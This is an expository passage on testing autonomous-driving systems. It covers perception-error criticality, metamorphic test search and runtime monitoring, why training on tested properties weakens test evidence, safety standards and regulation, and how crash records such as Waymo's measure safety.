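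The effect of a perception error also depends on the traffic. Gu, Koufos and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Multi-Agent Testing for Emergent Failure Discovery in Autonomous Driving Systems*, simulated each scenario twice, once with accurate data and once with errors in positions and speeds. In one test configuration, perception faults occurred at similar rates on a motorway (14.3%) and at a roundabout (15.8%), but the collision rates were 2.0% and 11.5%. This suggests that similar errors are more dangerous at roundabouts. The evidence is early because the simulator was simple, the vehicle followed fixed rules instead of a learned model, and some of the roundabout collisions might have occurred without the errors.

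Better components tend to make better vehicles. *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2023) found that common detection scores correlated strongly with closed-loop driving performance when the detectors fed a planner called PlanT. Displacement error in the planner's path correlated less strongly, at 0.78 with the driving score and 0.77 with the number of collisions. This weakens the case for scores such as PKL, which judge a detector by its effect on a planner. These correlations can help a developer choose between detectors, but they do not show that the best one is good enough. The results may also differ with another planner.

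*Mind the Gap!* (2021) is more sceptical of tests on isolated models, because average error does not show how small errors lead to a failure. As a compromise for early development, *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) scores each perception error by the effort the vehicle would need to avoid a collision. Developers can use these scores to rank errors before a planner exists, but only a closed-loop test can show whether the vehicle would do what is needed in time.

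### Metamorphic search on a whole driving system

A tester can check properties of the vehicle's driving directly, instead of inferring the vehicle's safety from tests of its components. Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues did this in the CARLA simulator for InterFuser, a driving system that combines cameras and lidar (*Using Cooperative Co-evolutionary Search to Generate Metamorphic Test Cases*, 2024).

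CoCoMEGA keeps one collection of driving scenarios and another of alterations. It combines them into pairs of source and follow-up cases, simulates both cases, and measures how far the driving violates the expected relation between them. It then mixes and mutates the scenarios and alterations that produced the worst violations, while keeping some variety so that the search does not settle on a single fault.

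The search used 13 relations from earlier research, which fall into three groups. Five require the vehicle to slow by at least 20%, for example when a pedestrian appears at the roadside or night falls. Two require the steering to stay within one degree when fog or rain changes. The other six require steady steering when something about the vehicle or other road users changes.

Yousefizadeh and colleagues ran each method ten times, with up to 200 simulations per run. Each simulation took about two minutes. For the relations about slowing down, CoCoMEGA found an average of 3.8 distinct violations per run at a moderate severity threshold, compared with 2.1 for random search and 1.8 for an ordinary genetic algorithm.

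None of the methods found a violation of the weather relations. Yousefizadeh and colleagues suggest that InterFuser may handle changes in weather particularly well. If each pair in the random search needed two simulations, its ten runs covered about 1,000 pairs, so up to roughly 0.3% of similar pairs could still violate the relations. That limit applies to steering in simulated weather, not to whether the vehicle slows down enough in fog.

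Some of the other relations are questionable. One requires a vehicle avoiding an obstacle to steer the same way when the obstacle becomes larger, although a wider obstacle may require a wider path. The relations about slowing down, like some of AutoMT's, also lack an exception for a vehicle that is already moving very slowly.

Three safety experts rated the 50 most severe violations on a scale from 1 to 5. Their average agreement that a case involved a safety risk ranged from 4.1 to 4.5, and their average severity ratings ranged from 3.3 to 4.2. This is good evidence that the worst violations deserve attention. However, the experts saw only violations, with the moment of failure highlighted, so their ratings do not show whether they would have judged the passing cases to be safer.

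### Checking relations while driving

One reply to the problem of sampling is to keep testing after release. A car that checks a relation on every frame is always testing the conditions in which it is driving. Ayerdi, Iriarte and colleagues (2023), in *MARMOT*, built such a monitor for networks that steer from camera images. With a mirrored image, it works as follows:

1. The network receives a frame and outputs a steering angle s, which the vehicle uses.
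2. The monitor mirrors the frame and runs the network again, which gives an angle s′. The vehicle does not use this angle.
3. A mirrored road should produce the opposite angle, so the monitor calculates the error |s + s′|. If the network steers 5 degrees left on the original and 2 degrees right on the mirrored frame, the error is 3 degrees.
4. The monitor adds up the last ten errors, giving more weight to recent ones, so that a single odd frame is less likely to raise an alarm.
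5. It raises an alarm if the total is more than 10% above the highest total from a set of normal drives.

Four other relations require the steering to stay about the same when the monitor darkens the image, changes its contrast, adds noise or blurs it. Ayerdi and colleagues tested MarMot on a simulated car and on a small rover that followed a taped track at up to 0.4 m/s. They disturbed the camera images, added obstacles and bright lights around the rover, and replaced the steering network with ones they had deliberately trained badly. The table gives the share of cases in which the mirroring relation raised an alarm.

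| Situation | Rover, circuit 1 | Rover, circuit 2 | Simulated car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left the road after image or weather disturbance | 35% | 65% | 54% |
| Left the road after physical disturbance | 44% | 56% | Not tested |
| Left the road with a faulty network | 100% | 100% | 43% |
| Normal driving | 0% | 10% | 20% |
| Stayed on the road despite image disturbance | 50% | 8% | Not tested |
| Stayed on the road despite physical disturbance | 22% | 44% | Not tested |
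| Stayed on the road with a faulty network | 53% | 23% | Not tested |

The alarms in the first three rows are successful warnings, and those in the other four are false alarms if the aim is to predict that the vehicle will leave the road. The monitor was good at detecting the rover's faulty networks, but it also raised alarms in about half of the laps that a faulty network completed safely on circuit 1. A higher threshold could have separated the two groups perfectly in this data, but it would also have missed more of the other failures.

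The best relation depended on the vehicle. Changing the contrast detected 88% of the simulated car's failures with faulty networks, more than any of the other four relations, but it was one of the weakest for the rover. Developers therefore cannot assume that a relation chosen on one vehicle will work on another.

False alarms are a bigger problem when failures are rare. Suppose one drive in 1,000 ends in a failure, and a monitor detects 65% of failures but raises a false alarm on 10% of normal drives. In 1,000 drives, it raises about 100 false alarms and 0.65 correct ones on average, so fewer than one alarm in 100 precedes a failure. Stopping at every alarm would create new hazards, but the car could reasonably slow down instead.

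An alarm also has to come early enough to act on. When Ayerdi and colleagues required it one or two seconds before the rover left the track, detection of image disturbances became much worse. Requiring it four seconds ahead made almost no difference to the detection of faulty networks. A car at 15 m/s covers 30 metres in two seconds, so early warning matters more on the road than on a taped track.

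Monitoring checks the network on real scenes, so it doesn't depend on how well test scenes match them, but it still misses consistent mistakes. If the network steers towards the same kerb in every version of an image, the monitor raises no alarm. Ayerdi and colleagues acknowledge that satisfying a relation does not guarantee correct behaviour.

### Training on the tested property

Developers often use failed tests as training data, and the model then passes more of them. Deleting stationary road users during training, for example, made MultiPath++ less sensitive to deletions. This training can improve the model, but it also makes the test weaker evidence of how the model handles changes it has not seen.

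Suppose half of all candidate models are sound, meaning that they have learned to ignore irrelevant changes in general. A sound model passes a test with altered rain 95% of the time, and an unsound one passes 20% of the time. The probability that a passing model is sound is then 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.20), or 83%.

Now suppose the developers train every model on altered rain, and 90% of the unsound models pass because they have learned to ignore that effect. A pass then leaves the probability that a model is sound at 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90), or 51%, so it is almost no evidence of general soundness.

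A held-out property, which the developers never use for training or for choosing between models, can restore some of this evidence. If 20% of unsound models pass a test with dirt on the lens, a pass again gives an 83% probability that the model is sound. The property has to be different enough from the training alterations. Snow drawn by the same image generator might be so similar to the rain used in training that 60% of unsound models pass, and the probability after a pass is then only 61%.

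Testing the model on a strength of rain that was absent from its training is therefore a weak held-out test. Holding out a different kind of change is better, as is using real recordings for some of the tests. The held-out set also becomes less informative with reuse, because each time developers see its results and adjust the model, they fit the model to it a little more, even if none of its images enter the training data.

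### Standards, regulation and crash records

Under safety standards, tests like these are one part of a wider argument that a vehicle is safe. ISO 21448 covers hazards caused by inadequate design or performance rather than by a malfunction, such as a working detector overlooking a pedestrian. Developers following it are expected to reduce the risk from both known and unknown hazardous scenarios. A property test can uncover an unknown hazard, and Yousefizadeh and colleagues describe metamorphic testing as aligned with the standard because it can reveal undesirable behaviour in a system without a malfunction. This alignment does not mean that passing a set of metamorphic tests satisfies the standard.

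ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, addresses the safety of AI in road vehicles. UL 4600 requires a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a vehicle is acceptably safe. UL 4600 sets no pass mark for a model, so a violation rate below 0.1% doesn't by itself determine whether a vehicle conforms. Developers have to explain why that rate is low enough for their vehicle, including how they sampled the scenes and what happens after a violation.

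In Europe, Japan and other places that apply the United Nations vehicle regulations, an authority approves a type of vehicle before it goes on sale. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, requires that the system cause no reasonably foreseeable and preventable collisions. This requirement applies to the whole vehicle, so component tests can support an application for approval but are not enough on their own. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and NHTSA can investigate defects afterwards, as it did with how Waymo's vehicles behaved around school buses.

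Crash records measure safety more directly, because they cover the whole vehicle on real roads, but they require a lot of driving. Human drivers in the United States are involved in roughly one death per 100 million miles. By the 3/n rule, a fleet would have to drive 300 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher than one per 100 million. Waymo's fleet had driven about a third of that distance by July 2025.

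Less severe crashes happen more often, so they provide evidence sooner. Waymo's claim of 12 times fewer pedestrian injury crashes than human drivers is stronger evidence of safety than any violation rate in this field. But Waymo made the comparison itself, and its value depends on whether the human figure comes from similar streets and counts the same kinds of crash.

A fleet's total mileage also combines many versions of its software. The release that caused Waymo's cars to drive past stopped school buses was in use for about 11 weeks before the fix began. At two million miles a week, that is about 22 million miles. Even if no one had died, those miles alone would have been too few to rule out a death rate of almost 14 per 100 million miles.

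Developers can run property tests on a new release before it carries passengers, and can generate as many scenes with stopped school buses as they want. Crash records come later, but developers can use them to check the tests. If releases with fewer violations do not also have fewer crashes or near misses, the violations are a poor measure of danger, and the developers need to test different properties.
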